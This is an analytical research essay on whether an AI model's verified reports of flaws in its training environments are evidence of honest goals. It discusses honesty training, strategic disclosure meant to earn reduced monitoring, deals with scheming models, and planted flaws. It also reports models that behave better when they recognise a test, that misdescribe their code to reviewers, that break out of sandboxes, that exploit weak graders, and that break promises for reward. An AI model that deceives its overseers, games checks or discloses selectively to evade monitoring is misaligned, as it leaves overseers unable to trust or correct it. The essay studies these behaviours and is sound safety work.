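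The improvement was smallest for the model with the trained-in goal. It revealed its score-seeking in 36% of answers after honesty training, and in 10% when the researchers used prompting instead. The training was also closer to the subject than Li and colleagues' school questions, because half of it consisted of admitting to harmful instructions. The researchers could check these admissions because they had written the instructions. Training on these admissions alone improved honesty more than any other method in the study, although the researchers note that the admissions closely resemble one of the five settings.

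One published answer shows that a successful confession can be hard to use. With both honesty training and an honesty prompt, the model listed several specific habits, including recommending chocolate in recipes. It then said it had been instructed not to mention reward models. The published prompt contains no such instruction, though the model had been trained to conceal its goal and may have been describing that training. Someone without the researchers' records could check its recipes for chocolate but couldn't tell whether the instruction existed or what else the model might have meant.

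Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate honest-only output, marked with its own tags, where training would never encourage dishonesty. They hoped it would share the model's knowledge but not its tendency to lie. In some versions they made its style strange, with warnings in boxes drawn with keyboard characters. The separate output did no better than general honesty training. The model sometimes lied there too, and training that output made ordinary answers more honest.

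OpenAI's confessions similarly depend on a separate output with its own reward. Wang and colleagues' result therefore gives developers a reason to test whether a model's bad habits carry over into its confessions, even if the confession training never rewarded them. The result doesn't show that confessions will fail, because they trained models to imitate example answers, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

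### Goals that nobody planted

In all these tests of goals, the researchers had supplied the goal the model was hiding, so they could check its answers, just as developers can check a report about a grader when they have planted the flaws. GPT-4.1 could find its secret objective in its instructions, and it admitted to having one almost every time. The Claude model had to describe a tendency acquired in training, and it did so in about a third of its answers. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model could well be even less likely to disclose a goal that emerged by accident in ordinary training.

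It is also hard to establish that a model in such an experiment is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier successes and failures in lie detection are difficult to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had looked for similar evidence, with mixed results. When the model that needed a password was made to write the user's next message, it claimed there were mistakes in 77% of its wrong solutions, but also in 40% of its correct ones.

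Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that without confirmed examples of a model deceiving people strategically, researchers can hardly test whether a method for detecting such deception works. The same problem applies to honesty training. A model that admits to a secret it was recently given may not admit to a goal of its own, and researchers have no record of such a goal to check its answer against.

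The strict version of the view is still wrong, because the honesty that Li and colleagues taught with checkable facts carried over to statements about objectives. This transfer seems most reliable when training corrects real dishonesty and the model can easily state the secret. A typical report of an environment flaw involves no dishonesty to correct, and the model may be unable to state its motive accurately. So the developers of the date task have little reason to trust the model's explanation much more just because it was right about the grader.

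None of these studies started from reports of environment flaws, but researchers could build such a test from existing parts. They could train several copies of a model with a known, trained-in goal, rewarding some for verified reports of flaws and training the others for just as long in the same environments without that reward. They would then ask every copy about its goal and reward none of the answers. They could also compare copies that learned to admit their own hacks with copies that learned only to report faulty graders. If the rewarded copies revealed no more about the goal than the others, developers could keep using such a model's bug reports, but they should give no extra weight to what it says about its motives.

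## The view that a true disclosure can be a way to gain trust

A model with a hidden goal may have no use for the exit line. It might want to keep its present values through later training, or to reach systems that its developers have closed to it. A point on the date task helps with neither, so the model loses almost nothing by reporting the flaw. Once the developers have confirmed the flaw, they may be more willing to believe the model's claim that it only wanted the point.

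A strategic discloser is a model that tells its developers true things so that they will believe false ones. It would have reason to prefer flaws that nobody has discovered, because these impress people most. It would also check its reports carefully, since a false alarm would damage its record. A strategic discloser would therefore try hardest to supply the same features, novelty and accuracy, that make a disclosure good evidence about the grader.

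Disclosing a flaw to gain trust is worse for developers than a habit of reporting whatever earns reward. A model with that habit may describe its motives wrongly, but it gains nothing in particular if people believe the description. A model that discloses flaws to gain trust does benefit from being believed, especially when developers respond to its good record by monitoring it less or giving it more access.

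### An informant who tells the truth for a time

In economics, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability, so people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. An enemy can do the same for a while, and the theory also describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting that reputation.

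In an invented example, an adviser answers ten minor questions and then one major one, and the listener learns after each answer whether it was true. A hostile adviser gains 1 from a successful lie on a minor question and 20 from a successful lie on the major one. After one lie, the listener never believes the adviser again. The hostile adviser therefore does best by answering all ten minor questions truthfully, as a friendly adviser would, and then lying on the major one.

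The listener has learned nothing from those ten rounds about whether the adviser is a friend, because an enemy would have given the same true answers. If the chance of a friend was 90% at the start, it is still 90%. The true answers are evidence only if some enemies would have lied by then. If half of them would have, ten true answers raise the chance that the adviser is a friend to about 95%.

A dishonest model may have a reason to build a record of true disclosures even if developers are fairly suspicious of it, as long as they haven't ruled out that it is honest. Earlier formal analyses of some games with a fixed number of rounds had found that players had no reason to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small uncertainty about a player's payoffs is enough to give that player a reason.

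Some of the assumptions look different when the informant is an AI model. Unlike a human adviser, a model usually doesn't remember what it has said, so in each attempt it would have to work out the same policy again from what it knows about how developers use reports. Developers also replace models often, so a model has to benefit from its reputation quickly or care about what its successors do with it.

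The biggest difference from the example is in the lie. There, the listener finds out about the lie, so the enemy saves it for the question that matters. A model's false statement about its goals may never be discovered, so a strategic model doesn't have to wait. Every time it reports a real flaw, it can misdescribe its goals in the same message. This makes the strategy easier, but developers have an obvious defence. They can keep a separate record of the claims they have checked and not let it increase their trust in the claims they haven't.

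### Deals with models that may be scheming

The closest argument to this in writing about AI comes from proposals to make deals with schemers, models that hide their goals and act strategically to advance them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical schemer in 2028 that is too weak to seize control of the company that runs it. The model finds several security vulnerabilities in its datacentre, decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of getting caught, and doesn't report them.

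Redwood would try to buy that information. The developers would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests, and in return the model would report the vulnerabilities it knows about, stop sabotaging safety research and demonstrate how it is misaligned. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the model had kept the deal, perhaps with much better tools for understanding its motives.

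The vulnerabilities in this story are the kind that a strategic model could disclose without hurting its plans. Redwood Research borrows from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational parties go to war, in which each side has private information about itself and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. A model in that position could disclose the vulnerabilities it will never use, gain trust for doing so, and stay silent about the one it still hopes to exploit.

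Payment might also lead a model that has hidden nothing to claim that it is a schemer. Redwood expects some models to ask for deals without having anything to offer, and it leans towards paying only those that really are scheming and can help. One commenter on the proposal suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, since a misaligned model may be unable to prove that it is misaligned.

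It isn't clear what would count as compelling evidence. One of Redwood's examples is a model that shows it can reason covertly. Developers could confirm this ability, but a harmless model might have it too, so the demonstration wouldn't show what the model's aims are.

Unlike ordinary bug reporting, a deal still gives a model with hidden goals a reason to admit them, as long as the model believes the deal. Without one, the model does best by denying those goals when developers ask, no matter how many flaws it has reported.

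### How much a report should change the developers' minds

The developers of the date task can put rough numbers on their uncertainty. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of model. The developers estimate how likely they are to have each kind and how likely each kind is to file a report, then update the first estimate when a true report arrives.

| Kind of model | Belief at the start | Chance of a rewarded report | Belief after it | Chance of an unrewarded, costly report | Belief after it |
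|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally honest | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Reports only what is rewarded | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Strategic discloser | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The developers update each starting belief by multiplying it by the chance of a report and dividing by the total of these products. For the rewarded report, the products are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.07, which add up to 0.79. The belief that the model is generally honest barely changes, becoming 0.40/0.79, or about 0.51. Ten such reports, treated as independent, would raise it only to 0.54, and more reports could never raise it past 0.56, because the reward-driven model files them as often as the honest one.

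The unrewarded report is much stronger evidence because the three kinds of model behave differently without a reward. An honest model still files the report more often than not. A model that reports only for reward has no reason to file it, and a strategic discloser would rather keep the flaw. Multiplying the prior probability of each kind by its chance of reporting gives 0.30, 0.04 and 0.005, so the probability that the model is generally honest rises to about 0.87.

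A disclosure is evidence of honesty only if it disadvantages the model and no reward makes up for that. A strategic model can file a report that doesn't disadvantage it whenever it likes, even without a reward. If the report does disadvantage the model but the reward makes up for it, a reward-driven model will file it too.

The figure of 0.05 for the strategic discloser may also be too low. Such a model accepts losses to gain trust, so it might be willing to file a report that looks like a sacrifice. If it files the unrewarded report as often as an honest model does, with a chance of 0.6, the probability that the model is generally honest rises to only 0.75, and the probability that it is a strategic discloser rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Developers who announce that they will trust models for making reports that involve a sacrifice are offering a reward, even if the reports earn no points.

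To be good evidence of honesty, a disclosure therefore has to give up something the hidden goal needs. A model with such a goal would find it much harder to give up a flaw that lets it edit the record of its own actions than to give up the exit line. If a model reports dozens of weak tests but never a weakness in the monitoring, developers should find out whether it had noticed any. A report that exposes the model to closer scrutiny is better evidence of honesty than a report of another bug in a grader.

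Training a model to report flaws removes both conditions. It rewards reporting, and a bonus like Dearnaley's makes up for what the model loses by reporting. A model trained this way may also keep filing reports where they earn no reward. If training raises the reward-driven model's chance of an unrewarded report from 0.1 to 0.6, the same report raises the probability that a model is generally honest to only 0.55. Developers who want to use reports as evidence of character would have to leave some kinds of disclosure out of training, and they would get fewer useful bug reports as a result.

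### Estimating what a model leaves out

Developers can also detect a strategic discloser by what it doesn't report. They can roughly estimate the number of omissions by planting flaws, which Dearnaley proposed as a way to catch silent hacking. If they plant 20 flaws, the model might report 15, or three-quarters. If it also reports 12 flaws they didn't know about, and it reports real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then it could have reported about 16 real flaws and left out about four.

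Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 51% to 91%, so there could be anywhere from one to twelve undisclosed flaws.

The estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as easy to notice as the real ones. The planted flaws may well be easier to notice, because developers plant the kinds of flaw they can think of, and the undiscovered ones are those they missed. In that case the model reports a smaller share of the real flaws than of the planted ones, and more than four remain.

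The model may have overlooked the five planted flaws it didn't report, rather than concealed them. The developers can check the transcripts to see whether it used any of them or mentioned them in its reasoning. In Gomez's experiment, Claude Fable 5's reasoning identified many faults that it never reported, so the gap between what a model notices and what it reports can be large even when there is no sign of a plan. A pattern in the omissions would suggest strategy, for example if the model reported nearly all the planted flaws in the tests and hardly any of those in the monitoring.

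The method fails if the model can tell planted flaws from real ones. A model might recognise all 20 planted flaws and report every one, but report only 12 of 40 real flaws. The developers would calculate a reporting rate of 100% and conclude that the model had left nothing out, although it had not reported 28 of the real flaws.

Planting flaws may also make deals with models harder. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers should be able to make promises that a misaligned model can believe. This is already difficult because people control so much of what models see. A model that has learned to expect traps has more reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test.

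### What Fable 5.2 does when told about a test

A forum post from November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports evidence of this weakness. peralice placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment with a tempting, planted shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. peralice then told the model, in a line at the top of the prompt, that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

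A drop of that size would badly distort an estimate based on planted flaws. If every trap were as obvious as that line, developers would expect about 70 shortcuts in 1,000 runs of this environment, but without the line there would be about 340.

peralice calls the findings very tentative, the work of a couple of days. Because the measurements are expensive, they tried only one change to the prompt, the one that had seemed most telling in an earlier study. They had first titled the post "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". They later changed the title, referred readers to a comment by Tim Hua, and wrote that they were no longer so sure the description was true.

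In the experiment, peralice told the model about the test, whereas developers who plant a flaw don't tell the model about it. The result therefore shows how the model behaves once it knows about a test, but gives little evidence of how often it would work this out on its own. The experiment also did not measure reporting. It is reasonable to guess that when observed, a model that takes fewer shortcuts would also disclose more, but nobody has tested this.

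Anthropic has some evidence on unprompted recognition. It audited Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, using tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

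The same doubt applies to an otherwise encouraging result. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the scenarios as tests, its behaviour elsewhere could be worse.

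Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 36% and 35% for awareness in Anthropic's audits, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Most of that difference must have another cause, unless the audits poorly predict what the models recognise in a sandbox.

Good behaviour under test can also have an innocent explanation. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found in 2025 that this earlier model behaved unusually well once it had recognised a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected that the model behaved better because recognising a test reminded it of its ethical principles, not because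 it wanted to fool the evaluator. The line in peralice's prompt could work in the same way. Whatever the reason, an estimate based on planted flaws would be too low.

### When a clean record misleads a reviewer

peralice found something else that bears more directly on trust. Fable 5.2 had cheated in almost none of the environments in a benchmark that their group, Goodhart Labs, was developing. Its average was about 10%, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. When the graders flagged some of its runs as cheating, peralice read what the model had written about them and at first concluded that the graders were wrong. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its solutions. It claimed to have used numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the code did.

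This is close to what a strategic discloser would want. A model that seemed remarkably honest gave a false account of its work, and an experienced evaluator briefly believed it over a correct warning. But the false account doesn't look like careful strategy. Anyone could expose it by comparing the numbers with the code, and a model protecting its reputation should avoid such lies. An attempt to make a bad solution look acceptable, or a mistake in describing the code, explains the false account at least as well.

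The rest of the evidence doesn't suggest a consistent plan either. For comparison, peralice ran the model on an ordinary benchmark task with known weaknesses and raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. The model exploited the weaknesses by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, so the improvement is narrower than the benchmark average suggests.

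Temptations can affect a model even when it resists them. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* summarises a press report on another Goodhart Labs test, in which Fable 5.2 had to do difficult arithmetic in its head. The tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model hardly ever used it that way, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs when the calculator was available, compared with 6 of 19 when it wasn't. Goodhart Labs interpreted this as saving effort rather than full sandbagging. The samples are small, but planting a flaw may similarly change how a model works on the rest of a task, including how thoroughly it looks for other flaws.

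### The experiment that nobody has run

The best reply to this view is that no experiment has yet shown a model reporting real flaws to gain trust. OpenAI's error analysis of its confessions found no deliberate omissions. Much of the worrying behaviour also has a simpler explanation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Such a model would hide its hacks even if it had no further goal to protect.

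The reply is limited because a model that successfully used disclosure to gain trust would look honest. Researchers can still look for the abilities such a model would need, some of which have begun to appear. One is reasoning about how current behavior will affect later training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 recognized that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model considered how training would affect its honesty if the honest answer scored worse. GLM-5.3, a model from another developer, raised the concern in its reasoning that dishonest hacks "could poison training data".

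N8 Programs calls these cases "sparks of scheming", too poorly integrated to count as actual scheming, and finds the stated motives mostly benevolent. Even so, a model that can work out how its answers will change its training could presumably work out how its reports will change its developers' opinion of it. Scheming also involves the ability to act without detection. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than before, but still rated the risk from misalignment as low.

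In a direct test, researchers would train the model to pursue a goal they had chosen, such as adding a particular software library to every project and keeping this secret. They would then let it work in environments with two undisclosed flaws. The exit-code flaw would not help the model spread the library. The other flaw, in the filter that reviews new code, would let the model add the library unnoticed.

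In half of the runs, a good record of verified reports would lead to fewer reviews. In the other half, reviews would be assigned at random, regardless of reports. No run would offer points for reporting. At the end, the researchers would ask the model about its goals.

A strategic discloser should report the exit-code flaw more often when reports lead to fewer reviews. It should keep quiet about the filter in both settings, deny having a hidden goal, and add the library more often once reviews become rare. A generally honest model should report both flaws whether or not it gains anything by doing so. A model that reports only for reward should rarely report either flaw, unless it treats fewer reviews as a reward.

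The model might not have reported the filter simply because it hadn't noticed the flaw, so the researchers would need a second copy with the same training but no secret goal. If that copy reported each flaw in 60% of runs, while the copy with the goal reported the exit-code flaw in 60% and the filter in only 10%, it would be hard to explain the difference as a failure to notice the filter.

The researchers could begin by writing the goal into the model's instructions and telling it that being trusted would help it achieve that goal. Success in this version would show only that the model can carry out the strategy. The more important version would use a goal from training and give no hint about what to do, to see whether the model comes up with the strategy. The researchers would also have to measure how often the model suspected it was being tested, since a model like Fable 5.2 might behave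 well for that reason alone.

Even a clear positive result would not show whether ordinary training produces such models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. The framework has been tested on several training pipelines. Researchers could use it to check whether selective reporting becomes more common when training rewards verified reports. If it does, a scheme meant to encourage openness would make the reports less trustworthy as evidence about the model.

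## The view that a model may be sincere and still wrong about its goals

Suppose the model on the date task is trying to tell the truth. It can report the exit line by reading the file it submitted, but it has no comparable record of why it added the line. Its tendency to write such lines developed over many training attempts that it doesn't remember, and any reasoning it wrote down may not have influenced the choice. The model will still give a motive if the developers ask for one, and it may believe what it says.

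A model's account of its goals could be sincere but still inaccurate. A verified report shows that the model was accurate about the grader. At best, it also makes the model's account of its goals more likely to be sincere. Suppose the developers think there is a 60% chance that the model is sincere about its goals, and that a sincere account would be right 40% of the time. The chance that the account is both sincere and right is then 24%. If the report raises the chance of sincerity to 90%, the combined chance rises to 36%. Even proof of sincerity would only raise it to 40%.

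People have the same difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recounts experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. Those participants could still have reliably reported what they had chosen.

An account can also be true by luck. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate. A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. If the model would say "I only wanted the point" whatever its motive was, the sentence might be true, but the developers would learn nothing about the motive from it.

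### What models can say about their own tendencies

The most encouraging evidence comes from tendencies that researchers deliberately trained into models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models could then describe the behaviour without being trained to do so. A model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

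That is a true and fairly general fact about the model, and nobody had told the model about it. But it describes only the model's behavior, and it would be true whether the model wanted to harm its users or had merely picked up bad habits.

Plunkett and colleagues studied something closer to a model's reasons. They trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, which set how much each feature of an option counted. In choosing between flats, for example, price could count twice as much as size. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each feature. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the stated and real weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Models without the training could not guess the weights, so common sense about people's preferences doesn't explain the result.

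Training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalled without observing its own decisions. Developers could still use that fact while it remained true, but further training might change those preferences and leave the stored description out of date.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that faithful self-description emerges much later in training than the behaviour it describes. A model could therefore have a tendency for some time before it can describe that tendency correctly. Models that report environment flaws during a training run would still be at this stage.

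Researchers have also tested models for self-knowledge by planting an idea in a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can sometimes answer accurately, and that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of those tested. It also warns that models may make up claims about their mental states. Repeating the question may not expose this, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models gave consistent, human-like descriptions of their personalities that did not match their behaviour.

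### Asking a model how often it will cheat

Most of these tests compare a model's answers with its own behaviour. A match could come from self-knowledge, or only from knowledge of how AI models usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set out to separate these two explanations in *Strangers to Themselves*.

The researchers used nine evaluations, each with many conditions, covering reward hacking, lying under pressure, giving in to users and other behaviour. In the evaluation on giving in, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rate in each condition. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

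Blandfort and Pawar put the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and also tried to predict each model's behaviour from other models. The correlations between predicted and measured rates were:

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
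| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.89 |

So a developer would have learned far more about where a model would reward hack by watching other models than by asking the model itself. Models' descriptions of themselves seem mostly to have described AI assistants in general. They were also flattering, since on the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

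Reward hacking is not the best test of self-knowledge, though. Only about 10% of the reliable variation in it was specific to a model, so each model had little distinctive behavior to predict. Models differed much more on long tasks with tools. Their predictions about themselves were also weak there, but they were shown only the start of each task.

The frontier models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable advantage in knowing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. Some became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

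The study can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. It also covered how often models do things, not why they do them. Someone may know why they lose their temper without knowing how often they do it. Still, if a model can't predict when it will hack, its developers have little reason to rely on its explanation of why it does.

### Forty-seven true reports and a false account

Developers can test a model's account of its goals without deciding whether the model is lying or mistaken, because different goals predict different behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing study, for example, four teams of people investigated a model and its hidden objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Anthropic built this model by the same recipe as the score-seeking model that Wang and colleagues tested for honesty, which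 read descriptions of 52 errors in reward models but practised exploiting only 47.

According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, reinforcement learning also penalised the model for admitting its objective. The researchers then tested the model on the five errors it had never practised exploiting, and it exploited those too.

If this model had truthfully reported all 47 errors, including the preference for chocolate in recipes, the developers could have confirmed each one by scoring two versions of an answer. If the model had also said that these were 47 separate habits with no common aim, its account of its goals would have been false, even though every claim the developers had checked was true.

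Further checks on the 47 errors wouldn't show whether the model wants high scores or has 47 separate habits, because training had taught it to exploit those errors either way. The other five are a better test because the model had only read about them. It would have a reason to exploit them if it wanted high scores, but no particular reason if it had only learned the 47 habits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with separate habits has a 10% chance of exploiting each untrained error, and a score-seeking model has a 60% chance. Exploiting exactly four of the five errors is then 576 times as likely for the score-seeking model (0.6⁴ × 0.4 against 0.1⁴ × 0.9). This assumes the five observations are independent. If the model treats all the errors alike, five observations give little more evidence than one, and exploiting the errors favours the score-seeking explanation by only about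 six to one.

The model might also have been copying whatever its documents described. But according to the same notes, when the researchers described new biases in the prompt, the model followed those that concerned reward models more than others, which makes simple copying less likely.

The training had punished admissions, so the study isn't an example of a sincere mistake. A model without that punishment might give the same false account and believe it, but the five untrained errors would show just as well that the account was false. Questioning alone would probably have revealed less. Sheshadri and colleagues' open copy of the model also seems to have acquired the general objective, and according to the *Open Source Replication*, attempts to uncover that objective from the model's answers alone fail.

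Developers could apply the same reasoning to the date task. Each explanation below fits the exit line, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere:

| Explanation | The tests remain, but nothing scores them | A new kind of flaw that earns the point | A flaw that gives extra access but no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of adding the line when it sees tests | Adds the line | Ignores it | Ignores it |
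| A desire for the point and nothing else | Leaves the line out | Uses it | Ignores it |
| A desire for the point and for wider access | Leaves the line out | Uses it | Uses it |

The last column tests whether a model that says "I only wanted the point" also had another aim, but it covers just one of the other aims the model might have. The first column works only if the model believes that the attempt won't be scored, and developers can't make it believe this just by saying so.

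### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that serves the developers and a model that serves the grader behave alike. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tell the two apart by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards.

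The researchers also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Some models recognised the conflict as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a short label naming the task "subtle_bug", GPT-5.5 leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

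The main method therefore changes the model's weights. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, graders reward one coding style (single quotation marks, for example) while OpenAI's leadership wants another (double ones). The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. There are about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. None of them shows a model acting on a preference, because the copies might then imitate that behavior.

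The opposing preference is essential because a copy that learned only that graders like single quotation marks might use them after inferring that users like them too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented EU rule on coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse it.

The basic measure is a difference between two rates:

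Grader gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

For coding styles, the researchers usually compare log odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish its task, but can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use it. When the documents said that graders rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise in 87% of runs. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise in 9%, a gap of 78 points. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

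The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents. Reading that graders reward finished tasks barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already assumed they did. It almost stopped breaking promises after reading documents that said graders reward honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership would rather it finished the task.

In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify compliance reports, the gap was again small early in training and large later. On coding styles, averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less.

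To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also favours their method. They also tested two reward-hacking models trained by Redwood Research. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

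The three trained models also allow a rare comparison of stated and actual goals. Before giving them any documents, the researchers asked each model directly which party it optimised for. The grader-pleasing model named the right party in 99% of answers, the leadership-pleasing model in 94% and the user-pleasing model in 82%. In new situations where the parties disagreed, the models acted for the party they had named in roughly 70% of cases.

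Here the models' accounts of their goals were broadly right, which counts against the strongest form of this view. But the training examples included reasoning that presented pleasing the chosen party as the model's own aim, so these models had been trained on the correct account many times, unlike a model whose goal emerged by accident.

### Testing a claim not to care about the score

Suppose the model on the date task says it doesn't care about its score, and that it used the exit line because it thought the developers only wanted the tests to pass. The developers could train two copies. The first would learn that graders reward any pass, however the model gets it, and that developers prefer an honest failure. The second would learn the reverse. Both would then attempt the date task with a prompt that doesn't mention anyone's preferences.

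If the model follows its developers' wishes, as it claims, the first copy should use the exit line less often than the second. If the first copy uses it in 70% of attempts and the second in 15%, beliefs about the score have a large effect on the model's behaviour, and that claim is false whether or not the model believes it.

A large gap would count against the claim more strongly than a small gap would support it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results. With an unfamiliar model, a small gap might mean only that the model had not adopted the new beliefs. Models also sometimes failed to apply these beliefs in complex tasks, even when they could state them correctly on request.

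Researchers could test the reporting of flaws in the same way, though Højmark and colleagues did not. They would train one copy of the model to believe that graders reward such reports while developers would rather it got on with the task, and train another copy to believe the opposite. If the second copy almost stopped reporting, the original model's verified disclosures would mostly reflect what it thought graders wanted.

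The claim "I only wanted the point" is harder to check. A large gap would fit this motive, but also others. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence, as a strategic discloser might. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possibilities, such as a model that wants training to reinforce each of its actions, or one that wants to be deployed whatever its score. In ordinary training, all of these motives could lead a model to the exit line. To tell two of them apart, developers would have to find situations where they conflict, for example where a lower score makes deployment more likely, and then repeat the work for the next pair.

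### Side effects and unstable goals

Fine-tuning on invented documents changes the model that developers want to understand. Fine-tuning the early o3 snapshot on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, even when the documents described graders who rewarded finishing the task. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two fine-tuned copies largely cancels out any effect they share equally, but not an effect on only one copy. The researchers did not broadly compare the original and altered models on unrelated tasks.

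The new beliefs also interacted with the goals that the models already had. The researchers trained the leadership-pleasing model on documents saying that EU law preferred one coding style and the leadership preferred another. When asked about the leadership's preference, the model answered correctly 99% of the time, but when asked about the EU's, it did so only 31% of the time. In 18% of its answers about the EU, it recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it always stated the EU's preference correctly. If a goal can distort a factual answer this much, it could presumably distort an answer about motives too.

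More capable models may also realize that the documents are false. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt and found one in which a model considered that the information might be false, but the search could catch only doubts that the models wrote down. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the technique might not work on models with a more coherent picture of the world. The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks.

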